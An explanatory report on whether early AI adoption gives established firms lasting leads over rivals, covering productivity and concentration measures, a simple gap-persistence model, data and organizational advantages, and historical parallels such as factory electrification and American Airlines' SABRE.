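# Does AI adoption create lasting gaps between established firms in the same industry?

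## What counts as lasting divergence between rival firms?

The artificial intelligence (AI) that businesses use is software that has learned from data to do work such as forecasting demand, spotting fraud, drafting documents or writing code. Firms in the same industry have adopted it at different speeds and in different ways. One insurer may process most of its claims with a system its own engineers built, while a competitor gives a few clerks a chatbot and another uses no AI. Economists want to know whether such differences create performance gaps between rivals, and whether those gaps close once the slower firms catch up.

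The rival firms are incumbents, meaning they were already established in their industry when a given AI technology became available. Whether a firm is an incumbent therefore depends on the technology. A bank founded in 2015 is an incumbent for the chatbots that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but not for the fraud-detection models that older banks used in the 1990s.

Adoption means whether a firm uses AI at all, and depth of use means how much it uses AI and in how many of its activities. The insurer with the claims system and the insurer with the chatbot are both adopters, so measuring only adoption would miss the differences in their depth of use and their AI stacks. An AI stack consists of the model (the trained program that turns an input into a prediction or a text), the data, the software that links the model to the firm's other systems, and the work processes that staff have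 built around them. Proprietary AI is AI that a firm develops or substantially adapts itself and that rivals cannot buy. A vendor tool is a product that an outside supplier sells to any firm on similar terms. Many firms combine the two by renting a model and supplying their own data and processes.

Lasting divergence is a gap between rivals that remains after the slower firm has adopted comparable AI or has had years to do so. A lead that appears the year after one firm adopts AI does not yet qualify, because it is too early to tell whether the lead will outlast the firm's head start.

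### Four ways to measure a gap

Researchers compare rivals on productivity, market share, profit margin and market value.

The University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, describes productivity as efficiency in production: how much output a business gets from a given set of inputs. The most common version is labour productivity, or output per worker or per hour. It has a weakness that matters for AI. Suppose a firm with 100 staff replaces ten of them with software that costs exactly what their wages did, and output stays the same. Output per worker rises by 11%, yet the firm spends as much as before to make as much as before. Total factor productivity (TFP) avoids this by comparing output with all measured inputs together. In its usual form,

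TFP = Y / (K^α × L^β × M^γ)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials and other bought-in inputs. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. TFP is therefore a leftover, the part of output for which the measured inputs do not account. If a firm spends years building data and routines for its AI, and its accounts do not list them as capital, whatever they contribute turns up in its TFP.

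Market share is a firm's part of its industry's sales. Profit margin is the part of its revenue that remains after costs. The markup is the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of producing one more unit, so it leaves out fixed costs such as the expense of developing a system. Market value is what investors would pay for the whole firm. It depends on the profits they expect over many years, so it can jump before anything else changes and fall back if those profits don't come.

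These measures can give different results for the same event. Suppose firms A and B each spend $80 to make a unit that they sell for $100, and AI then cuts A's cost to $72.

| Firm A | Before AI | After AI, same price | After AI, lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | $80 | $72 | $72 |
| Price per unit | $100 | $100 | $90 |
| Units made per $1,000 of inputs | 12.5 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Revenue per $1 of inputs | $1.25 | $1.39 | $1.25 |
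| Profit margin | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| Market share | Level with B | Level with B | Above B, if customers respond |

A is now 11% more efficient whichever price it picks. If it keeps the old price, its percentage margin rises and its market share stays the same. If it passes the saving on to customers, its percentage margin returns to its original level, but its market share may grow. A then earns $18 on each unit instead of $20, so its total profit rises only if it sells at least 11% more units, and investors will value the firm based on that profit.

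The revenue row is hard to interpret. Statistical agencies rarely know how many units a firm makes, so researchers usually measure output by revenue, adjusted for price changes across the industry. By this measure, firm A gains nothing in the case where it cuts its price. Syverson reports that more efficient producers tend to sell at lower prices, so revenue-based figures understate the productivity gaps between producers. Revenue can also overstate a firm's productivity if the firm faces little competition and can therefore charge more.

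Most firms probably end up somewhere between the two columns. In a 2026 essay on AI and productivity, Syverson points out that, outside some odd theoretical cases, even a monopolist wants to lower its price when its costs fall. Customers can also push for lower prices. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) describes Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi pressing their outside lawyers over the time AI saves, and The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes similar demands on Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms. If the clients win and every large law firm cuts its prices by the same amount, AI will have made legal work cheaper without creating a gap between the firms.

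### Concentration and who is on top

To describe a whole industry instead of a pair of firms, economists often use concentration, the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20:

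30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A market of very many small firms has an index near zero, and a monopoly has one of 10,000. US competition authorities generally regard a market with an index between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. If one of the two leaders in the example took ten points of market share from one of the small firms, the index would rise to 3,000.

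The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) describes the spread of firm sizes in an industry at one date. It doesn't show which firm holds which size, so it cannot measure the persistence of any one firm's lead. Suppose two leaders each have 30% of the market and two followers each have 20%, which gives an HHI of 2,600. If the leaders fall to 20% each over a decade and the followers rise to 30%, the index is still 2,600, even though every firm has changed places. If the leaders instead keep their shares while ten firms with 4% each replace the two followers, the index drops to 1,960, even though neither lead has shrunk.

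Concentration in an industry can hold steady whether or not the leading firms keep their positions. Davies and Geroski (1997), in *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares*, followed more than 200 leading British firms from 1979 to 1986 and found that concentration was typically fairly stable "in spite of considerable market-share turbulence". *The State of UK Competition Report 2024*, from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, found that average HHI in 2022 was close to its 1997 level. Over roughly the same period, however, markups rose by about 10%, and the largest firms became more likely to keep their positions from year to year. The four industries with the highest markups, among them information services and temporary employment, were not especially concentrated.

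Measuring persistence directly requires tracking individual firms over time. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) took the top four firms by sales in each US industry and calculated how likely a leader was to have lost that position four years later. That chance has fallen since 2000. They also found that higher markups went with more turnover at the top, so a high markup is poor evidence that a firm's lead is safe. Different measures of persistence can also give different results. Victor Manuel Bennett found that a firm's chance of staying in the top ranks for another year had climbed steadily since the 1970s, while another measure of persistence peaked in the mid-1980s, fell until about 2000 and then recovered.

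Long leads were common well before modern AI. *The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2009) found that market leaders in Japanese manufacturing held their position for 20 years on average, counting from 1975. Chance alone would produce some of this persistence, because a firm far ahead needs a long run of bad years to lose first place. *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007) compared 23 years of data on 45 Japanese industries with a model in which a firm's prospects depend on its present position and not on how it got there. In at least some industries, leaders lasted longer than the model predicted. It would therefore be quite ordinary for a leader that adopted AI in 2023 to still lead in 2033, and AI's contribution would have to be shown separately.

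### How far apart rivals already were

The baseline productivity gap between rivals is large. Economists usually state such gaps as the natural logarithm of the ratio between two producers' productivity levels. Syverson ranked plants within narrow US manufacturing industries by total factor productivity (TFP) and found an average log gap of 0.651 between the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles. That is a ratio of 1.92, so the plant at the 90th percentile typically gets almost twice the output from the same measured inputs. These plants are close competitors. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) gives saw blade manufacturing as an example of how narrow the industries are. Other researchers have put the average ratio in China and India above five to one.

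Official statistics now track these gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) covers 86 US manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021 and compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, a milder contrast than Syverson's. In the average industry in 2021, the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour worked. The log gap in TFP rose from 0.462 in 1987 to 0.532 in 2021, when the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 1.7 times as much from the same inputs. The rise is smaller, from 0.457 to 0.489, when larger plants are given more weight. The gap also varies by industry, with a 2021 TFP ratio of about 1.8 among drinks manufacturers and 1.3 among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers.

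The baseline is less complete for the industries where AI currently matters most. Syverson notes that AI adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, but the Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* covers manufacturing and, at five-year intervals up to 2017, retail. Most of the figures also describe plants rather than firms, and one firm may own several plants.

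Productivity gaps also persist. Syverson reports that when researchers predict a producer's total factor productivity (TFP) from its TFP a year earlier, they typically find a coefficient between 0.6 and 0.8. A producer that is 10% above its industry's average this year will, on average, be 6% to 8% above it next year. More productive businesses are also more likely to survive, a finding that holds in almost every country and period economists have examined.

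### A gap that stays and a gap that fades

A small equation shows how a head start in AI would add to all this. Let A and B start level, and let gap(t) be the log gap in productivity between them in year t. Then

gap(t+1) = r × gap(t) + b × (A's adoption − B's adoption)

Adoption is 1 for a firm that uses AI in year t and 0 otherwise. b is the amount A gains on B in each year that A has AI and B does not, and r is the fraction of the existing gap that remains the next year. Both depend on factors like how easily B can copy or buy what A has.

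In this example, b is 0.02, so AI is worth about 2% a year to a firm whose rival has none. Firm A adopts AI three years before firm B, which then adopts AI that is just as good. Log gaps this small are almost equal to percentage gaps.

| Productivity gap between A and B | r = 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year of A's head start | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| After two years | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
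| After three years, when B adopts | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Five years after B adopts | 6.0% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Ten years after B adopts | 6.0% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

If r = 1, A's three-year head start leaves it permanently 6% ahead. If r = 0.8, the lead halves about every three years once B has adopted, and is almost gone after a decade.

Anyone with only a few years of data would struggle to tell apart the gaps of 6.0% and 4.9% in the row for year three, because the ordinary gap between a good plant and a mediocre one is nine times as large. The average TFP gap in the official manufacturing figures fell from 0.534 in 2018 to 0.494 in 2019, then rose to 0.543 in 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that changes in which plants it samples may explain some of these swings. Even with perfect measurement, a permanent lead with b slightly above 0.016 would reach 4.9% after three years,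 the same as the fading lead with b at 0.02. Only data from after B adopts can distinguish the two. And if A was already ahead when it adopted, as early adopters may well be, part of the gap is not due to AI.

Syverson's range of 0.6 to 0.8 is a natural starting point for a realistic value of r, and it would make the AI lead in the example temporary. But those coefficients average over all sources of productivity differences, from a lucky order or a reporting error, which is gone within the year, to good management, which may last for decades. A lead from AI could fade faster than the average or much more slowly. The coefficients do show that a wide spread of productivity, like a high HHI, is compatible with considerable changes in rank among producers. If r were 0.8 for every source of advantage, a plant with nearly twice its rival's productivity would on average be only about 7% ahead ten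 years later, even as new luck and new ideas kept the industry as a whole just as unequal.

If B never adopts and r = 1, the gap grows by another 2% every year without limit. If r = 0.8, the gap approaches b / (1 − r), or 10%, and is most of the way there after a decade. Both cases count as lasting divergence because B has had years to act, but with r = 0.8 the gap would start to shrink as soon as B adopted.

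## Why would an early lead in AI last, and what would erase it?

A head start in AI produces a bigger gap if the leader gains more on its rival each year (a higher b in the gap equation) or if the rival takes longer to adopt. The gap lasts longer if more of it carries over from one year to the next (a higher r). Most explanations of why a lead should or shouldn't last depend on one of these three factors, and some depend on two.

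### Fixed costs and vendors

Developing a system costs about the same whether a firm uses it on a thousand claims or a million. Suppose an insurer must spend $12 million a year to build and run its own claims system, which saves $20 on every claim. Insurer A handles 2 million claims a year, so the system costs it $6 a claim and leaves a net saving of $14. Insurer B handles 200,000. The system would cost it $60 a claim, so B sensibly does nothing. Building pays only if

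saving per claim × number of claims > yearly fixed cost

which here means more than 600,000 claims. Scale raises A's yearly gain, but the larger effect is on delay, because B won't adopt at all while building is the only option. A can also use its saving to cut prices, win customers and spread the $12 million more thinly still.

A software vendor can narrow the gap between A and B. If it offers a comparable system for $8 a claim, B saves $12 on each claim and the gap shrinks from $14 to $2. If the price then falls to $4, A saves more by switching to the vendor's system, and both firms save $16 a claim. The vendor has fixed costs too, but it spreads them over all its customers, so the size of any one customer matters much less. Something like this seems to have happened in France with cloud computing, which lets firms rent computers and software over the internet. *Cloud technologies, firm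 growth and industry concentration* (2024) reports that smaller firms' growth benefited more when they used the cloud for advanced applications, which probably carry higher fixed costs.

Vendors may charge high prices, though. Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* treats AI as an input that firms buy, and examines how market power among its sellers affects prices and industry structure among its buyers. A vendor without competitors could charge B nearly $20 a claim, and B would then hardly catch up.

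### Data feedback

A firm with more customers may also collect more data. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) describes a loop in which a firm uses data from its customers to improve its product, and the better product attracts more use. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two forms of this learning. In across-user learning, one customer's data improve the product for other customers, as when an insurer uses a fraudulent claim to improve its model's detection of later ones. In within-user learning, the product improves for a particular customer as that customer uses it, as when a writing assistant adapts to a client's house style. Across-user learning can widen a lead, because the leader's product improves even for people who currently buy from its rival. Within-user learning is better at slowing the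 decay of a lead, because even a rival with equally good software does not yet have data on the customer it is trying to win.

Both forms differ from the older idea of learning by doing, in which a factory's costs fall as it makes more. In an earlier working paper, *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright model customer data as raising what people will pay for the product, not as lowering its cost. That limits how many firms the loop applies to. An insurer whose clerks summarise emails with a chatbot may save money, but its customers see no improvement in their policies, so they don't send it more data.

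Executives often compare the loop to a network effect, in which a product such as a messaging app becomes more useful as more people use it. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that the loop is usually weaker than a network effect and less likely to lock customers in. A messaging app is useless without other users, but a new fraud model can be quite good before it is trained on any claims from its owner's customers. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, an article for managers, Hagiu and Wright write that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

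How much of an advantage it confers depends on what the next batch of data can still teach the firm. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, work this out formally. Every firm in their model tries to predict the best way to make its product, and the best way keeps shifting, as tastes or delivery routes might. The closer the prediction, the better the product. Each sale gives the firm a little noisy evidence about where the best way is heading. The firm's stock of knowledge, Ω, is the precision of its prediction, defined as 1 divided by the expected squared error. Leaving aside data that firms buy or sell,

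Ω(next year) = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ²) + new data

where ρ is how strongly this year's conditions carry over into next year, σ² is how much they shift by chance, and new data rise with the firm's output.

A firm that knows little can have increasing returns. Better predictions make each unit more profitable, so the firm produces more, and the extra sales bring in more data than it had the year before. In the gap equation, r is then above 1 and the lead grows by itself. At r = 1.1, a 6% lead becomes 9.7% in five years, even though the rival now has AI too. This happens only if the product's price is high enough, the cost of reorganising the firm around data is low, and extra capital adds output at a strongly diminishing rate. Otherwise, Farboodi and Veldkamp find that returns diminish from the start.

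The gains from more data eventually flatten, because a prediction error cannot fall below zero and some of what happens next year is unpredictable however much data a firm has. The table uses invented values (ρ = 1, σ² = 0.02 and an unpredictable error of 0.1) to show how quickly the gains flatten.

| New data each year | Stock of knowledge in the long run | Error that more data could remove | Total error |
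|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.061 | 0.161 |
| 40 | 69 | 0.014 | 0.114 |
| 400 | 445 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

Collecting ten times as much data cuts the total error by 29%. The next tenfold increase cuts it by 11%.

Old data also lose value, and the leader loses a larger share each year. Farboodi and Veldkamp derive a yearly depreciation rate of 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω), which rises with the amount a firm already knows (Ω). In an example with the same invented values, A starts with a stock of 20 and B with 5, and both then collect 4 units a year. A loses 29% of its old stock in the first year and B loses 9%. After five years A has 16.5 and B has 15.2, so A's fourfold lead has almost disappeared. A stays ahead permanently only if it keeps collecting more data than B. If A collected 8 units a year and B collected 4, their stocks would settle at about 24 and 16, and A's total error would be 13% smaller than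 B's.

How fast data loses value depends on what the firm is trying to predict. Under accounting rules, firms write data off over three years, like software, but Farboodi and Veldkamp expect data on where consumers live or what they like to keep its value for longer than data on orders to buy and sell shares. They also note that data can go on raising output without hitting the ceiling if a firm uses it for research and each discovery permanently improves its product.

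Latecomers are also at a disadvantage in the model. When all firms are short of data, good products are scarce and expensive, which rewards firms for expanding and learning. A firm that starts after its rivals have become data-rich faces low prices from the beginning and grows more slowly. If its first products are bad enough, it must make a loss before it can earn a profit. An incumbent that adopts AI late is better placed than a start-up because it already has customers, records and other income to cover the losses. Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues find in *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* that large firms gain from producing more data, but that small firms skilled at using data can overtake traditional incumbents if they can finance the early losses.

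### Organization capital and scarce staff

A firm with excellent data can still gain little from AI if its staff work as they did before. For example, an insurer that wants a model to settle simple claims has to decide which claims are simple, who checks the model and how often, how to handle appeals, and how the model connects to the payment system. It also has to retrain clerks who will now see only the difficult cases. It learns much of this by making mistakes. The durable knowledge it builds up in its processes, systems and routines is called organization capital.

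Farboodi and Veldkamp separate this kind of knowledge from prediction data because firms can trade data but not organizational knowledge. Insurer B can hire consultants, but it can't buy A's routines and quickly put them in place. B therefore takes longer to develop comparable AI, even if it bought the same model on the same day as A. Organization capital also slows the decay of A's lead, since routines don't go out of date as quickly as a dataset can.

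There is good evidence that firms take years to learn how to use a technology anyone can rent. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* examines how efficiently nearly 100,000 firms used cloud computing, and finds large and persistent differences between them. Firms became 33% more efficient in the first year after adopting and needed four years to reach a stable level. A head start of a few years was therefore valuable, but the firms that began as the least efficient learned fastest, which narrowed the spread by 60%. Rebuilding a claims department around AI is a much broader task than using cloud computing efficiently, so its lessons may take longer to learn and to copy.

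*Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* also finds signs of gradual learning. Firms that adopted the cloud had about 6.9% higher sales in the long run, and the effect grew over time. Because the estimate compares adopters with firms that had not adopted, it offers little evidence on whether the lead lasts once those firms adopt too.

Firms also need people with AI skills. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measures a firm's investment in AI by its AI-skilled employees. An early adopter that hires most of the experienced engineers in its city delays its rivals, who must wait, train their own or pay more. That protection lasts only while the engineers stay. An engineer who leaves for a rival knows which approaches failed at the early adopter, so the rival can skip them. Rivals will find it harder to hire away knowledge shared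 across a whole department of clerks, managers and engineers.

Wider AI adoption can reduce the leader's gain even if no workers move between firms. In the theoretical model of *Data and Inequality* (2026), firms with access to data use one input more intensively than firms without it. As more firms get data, that input becomes scarcer, and access to data is worth less to each of them. If the scarce input is AI engineers, for example, adoption by rivals raises the leader's wage bill.

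### Copying and competition

Rivals can often see what an AI system does without seeing how it works. An insurer that starts paying simple claims within the hour shows every competitor that this is possible, and roughly where to look. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) cite an article on the retailer Nordstrom for the point that it is hard to build an advantage on digital technologies because competitors can see and access them. Developers can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Swiss Finance Institute, summarising the work of the economist Roxana Mihet, gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a case where distillation made up for scarce computing power. Observation and distillation both shorten a lead that rests on proprietary AI by helping rivals catch up sooner.

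Vendors may also spread a leader's lessons. If a supplier improves its product using what it learns from A's staff or data, B gets the improvement in the next update. A can try to forbid this in its contract. Data that A buys are even harder to keep exclusive. *Data sales and data dilution* describes data as having a large fixed cost but costing nothing to copy, so the seller has a strong incentive to sell the same data to other customers.

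Competition can remove the profit from a lead without closing the productivity gap. Suppose firm B also gets the AI that cut firm A's unit cost from $80 to $72. Each can then profitably undercut the other's $100 price, and if the price settles at $90, both are back to their original 20% margin. A third firm, C, which still makes the product for $80, now earns a margin of only 11%. A no longer has an advantage over B, but C is at a disadvantage to both.

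In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, too, product prices fall as the whole industry accumulates data. *Data and Markups* finds that data can lower a product's markup by reducing the firm's risk or raise it by prompting the firm to invest, so markups are an unreliable sign of how far this process has gone. Market share may follow a similar course to profit. In the San Francisco Fed's model, described in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), large users gain share first, then lose some of it as smaller firms adopt AI.

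### The resource-based test and Carr's argument

Jay Barney's *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1991), an early statement of the resource-based view in management research, sets out four conditions that anything a firm owns or knows must meet to give it a lasting advantage. The resource must be valuable, meaning that it lets the firm cut costs or serve customers better, and rare among competitors. It must be hard to imitate, which Barney attributes to the firm's particular history, uncertainty about what causes its success, or relationships among people that managers can't create by order. It must also be hard to substitute, so that rivals can't get the same result another way.

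Barney defined a sustained advantage as one that remains after rivals have stopped trying to duplicate it, not as one that lasts a certain number of years. Lasting divergence is slightly broader, since it also includes a gap that remains because the rival never tried to close it, despite having years to respond.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2016), in *The Limits of Big Data's Competitive Edge*, applied the test to big data and concluded that big data fail it, because one firm's use of data does not stop another from using them and extra data cost almost nothing to produce. They advise firms to work on their strategy, skills and organizational competence instead. Their conclusion is convincing for data that many firms can collect or buy, but less so for records that only one firm's customers generate, such as thirty years of an insurer's claims. Even there, the advantage is limited because data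 lose value as they age.

Nicholas Carr made the best-known case against technology as a source of advantage in *IT Doesn't Matter*, a 2003 article in Harvard Business Review. He distinguished proprietary technologies, which one firm can keep to itself, from infrastructural ones such as railways and electric power, which are worth more when everyone shares them. An infrastructural technology can favour firms with early access or unusual foresight until standards settle, prices fall and everyone has it. Carr thought that information technology had largely reached that stage. Vendors were even building good business practices into their software, so firms that bought the same program also got the same way of working. He still considered IT essential, but no longer expected it to set a firm apart. He advised managers to spend less, let others go first and worry more about failures than about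 missed opportunities.

John Seely Brown and John Hagel replied to Carr in the same magazine. They agreed that the technology itself rarely distinguishes one firm from another, but argued that the gains come from new business practices it makes possible, and that firms differ greatly in their ability to develop those practices. Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan objected to the comparison with railways and electricity, arguing that computing had improved much faster and kept opening up new uses.

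Brown and Hagel disagree with Carr mainly over whether the practices come with the software. If a vendor can sell the whole rebuilt process, Carr is right, and the leader's organization capital is no longer protected from copying. If each firm has to work out the process for itself, rivals using identical software can still be far apart, as cloud users were for a time. McFarlan and Nolan's objection matters because a firm can stay ahead where new generations of technology keep arriving, even if none of its individual leads lasts. Like a firm whose rival never adopts, it makes new gains as the old ones fade, so its overall lead levels off instead of disappearing.

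The insurer with the chatbot and the insurer with the rebuilt claims process come out of Barney's test quite differently.

| Barney's condition | Chatbot licence | Rebuilt claims process |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | Yes, if it saves staff time | Yes, if claims cost less or customers get paid sooner |
| Rare | No, any insurer can subscribe | Yes, until other insurers finish their own |
| Hard to imitate | No, a rival can have it within days | Partly, since a rival must redo the work but can hire A's staff and study the results |
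| Hard to substitute | No, several vendors sell similar products | Uncertain, since a vendor may package a process that is good enough |

The licence may be well worth its price, but it fails the second condition because its head start lasts only until a rival buys one too. A firm whose employees have found unusually good uses for the chatbot might pass, but the resource would then be the practice they have developed, not the licence. The claims process probably gives a lead of several years. The biggest threat to that lead is substitution, because a rival that can buy something nearly as good does not need to copy the original. Owning the model inside the process helps only if the model does something that a vendor's model cannot.

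### When cheaper AI helps the leader

Falling AI prices should favour the follower, which can afford to adopt sooner. But they also make AI cheaper for the leader, which may have more uses for it. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made this argument about AI that needs less data to learn. Such AI might reduce the advantage of firms that are already rich in data, but those firms also tend to have products, customers and access to markets, so the same improvement can be worth more to them.

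In *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) built and tested a model in which firms use AI, which they define as computing capability, to turn raw data into knowledge. If a firm has too little AI for its data, more raw data overload it and leave it worse off, a problem they call informational entropy.

A much simpler version of their model shows why that matters. Each unit of raw data that a firm can process adds one unit to its knowledge, and each unit that it can't process subtracts 0.1, because staff waste time on it.

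| Units the firm can process | Knowledge of a firm with 100 units of raw data | Knowledge of a firm with 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 20 |
| 60 | 56 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 |

When computing is expensive and both firms can process only 20 units, the data-rich firm is behind. If computing then becomes cheaper for both on identical terms, the data-rich firm moves far ahead because the other firm has no more data to process. The model's first prediction is therefore that improvements in AI disproportionately benefit data-rich firms.

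The second is that access to processed data can substitute for computing. If the firm with 20 units gets another 40, already cleaned and organised, its knowledge triples without any new computing. The same 40 units would raise the knowledge of the data-rich firm in the bottom row by 40%. Mihet and her co-authors therefore expect access to processed data to make industries more dynamic and less concentrated.

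They tested both predictions on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events that changed what computing could do for firms in general. Amazon launched Amazon Web Services in 2006, which let firms rent computing power instead of buying servers. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the model design used in today's chatbots. An ordinary insurer or retailer caused neither event, so its own recent success can't explain the timing. The results supported both predictions. Cheaper and better computing favoured data-rich firms, while access to processed data helped firms with little AI and reduced concentration. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, presented the same two results in terms of firm growth.

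This is direct evidence against the idea that equal access to AI must close gaps, but the two dates don't rule out every other explanation. Firms rich in data in 2006 probably did more of their business online, and the smartphone arrived a year later. The evidence also doesn't show that the gains lasted. Data-rich firms would have gained more from the 2006 launch whether they still led in 2023 or had lost their lead by 2012. Only the first would be a lasting gap between firms that could all rent the same computers. It is even harder to tell whether gains from the transformer will last, because the data cover only six years after its introduction and few firms used such models in their daily work before ChatGPT.

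Language models may both strengthen an early lead and help other firms catch up. They are an improvement in computing, which favours firms with large archives. They can also turn scanned letters and handwritten notes into usable records at low cost, which helps an insurer whose thirty years of claims sit in filing cabinets. An insurer with no such archive would have to get processed data from someone else. In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the research, Gans (2024) concludes that how markets for data work will be a key factor in whether market power persists. Such markets may well develop for weather records or vehicle prices, but an insurer whose lead rests on its claims history has little reason to sell that history to competitors.

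## How long did leads from earlier technologies last?

Earlier technologies have a much longer record than AI, so they give better evidence of how long leads last. Factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, and two well-known computer systems from the 1960s ran long enough for competitors or regulators to respond.

### Electric motors in old and new factories

In 1990 the Stanford economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, to explain why businesses had bought so many computers with so little visible effect on productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, repeats one of his main facts, that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900, two decades after Edison patented the light bulb.

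*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories ran before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

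The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but it kept its shafts and belts.

During the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so the typical saving was less than 1% of total cost.

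The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, so materials travelled less. Cranes could move heavy parts through the space that the belts had filled. Workers had better light and cleaner air, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a growing firm could add a building without rehanging its shafts. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

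In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on driving their machinery with electric motors. They reported that output had often risen by 20% to 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and owners who were disappointed with the change had less reason to report their results at an engineering meeting.

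Devine's national figures show how long the wider benefit took to arrive.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In American factories, output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next decade. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, and then rose by half. These gains came just as individual electric motors became the usual way to drive a machine, although factories also changed in other ways in the 1920s.

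The change took time because toolmakers still designed most machines for belts, and few manufacturers wanted to write off equipment that worked. Some older plants kept their shafts until the 1960s. New plants had no old equipment to write off, and power companies made it easier to build them. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Small manufacturers, many of whom had rented a share of a landlord's turning shaft along with their floor space, could get electricity for the first time. As early as 1905, Detroit Edison lent them motors and did the engineering and installation free of charge.

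By 1929, having electricity no longer set a factory apart. A gap in layout could last much longer, because a firm with an old plant might not rebuild until the plant wore out. Carr's comparison of information technology (IT) with electric power therefore fits electric motors better than factory layouts. Devine's figures are good evidence of how long rivals can take to respond, but they don't track individual competitors, so they can't show how much of its lead an early rebuilder kept after its rivals rebuilt.

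### SABRE and the hospital ordering system

American Airlines developed SABRE, its computerised reservation system, with IBM in 1960. According to IBM, by the mid-1960s the system handled 7,500 reservations an hour and had cut the time for each from an average of 90 minutes to a few seconds. But IBM could sell the same skills to American's competitors. Delta soon had a similar system, and other airlines followed, often with IBM's help.

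American then gained a second lead from SABRE by putting it in travel agencies. The Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation* traces the idea to a 1967 experiment with terminals in a few busy agencies, and reports that fewer than 150 agency offices had SABRE as late as 1976. American opened the system to outside agents that year, according to the encyclopedia article *Sabre (travel reservation system)*.

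Agents came to use such systems to book many airlines' flights, and the airline that owned the system decided the order in which flights appeared. *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, a business-school case, explains that an owner could list its own flights first even if a competitor's were cheaper or more direct, and could charge other airlines for a better position. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that this preferential display and the resulting market share were the competitive reason for creating the system. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, adopted rules against biased listings in 1984.

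American lost its lead in processing speed once other airlines bought comparable computers. Its control of the agents' screens lasted about eight years before regulators restricted it, and competitors could not have ended that control just by installing faster machines. American still had a valuable business selling reservations technology, but that business became independent of the airline in March 2000. When the government let its rules on reservation systems lapse in 2004, American no longer owned the system that had once favoured its flights.

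The American Hospital Supply Corporation, a distributor of medical goods, let hospitals order its products by computer through a system called ASAP. Venkatraman (1992), in *Baxter healthcare*, dates ASAP to the early 1960s and ranks it among the best-known strategic information systems. A hospital that has built its purchasing around one supplier's system has a reason to keep ordering from that supplier, so ASAP could protect sales even after other distributors had computers.

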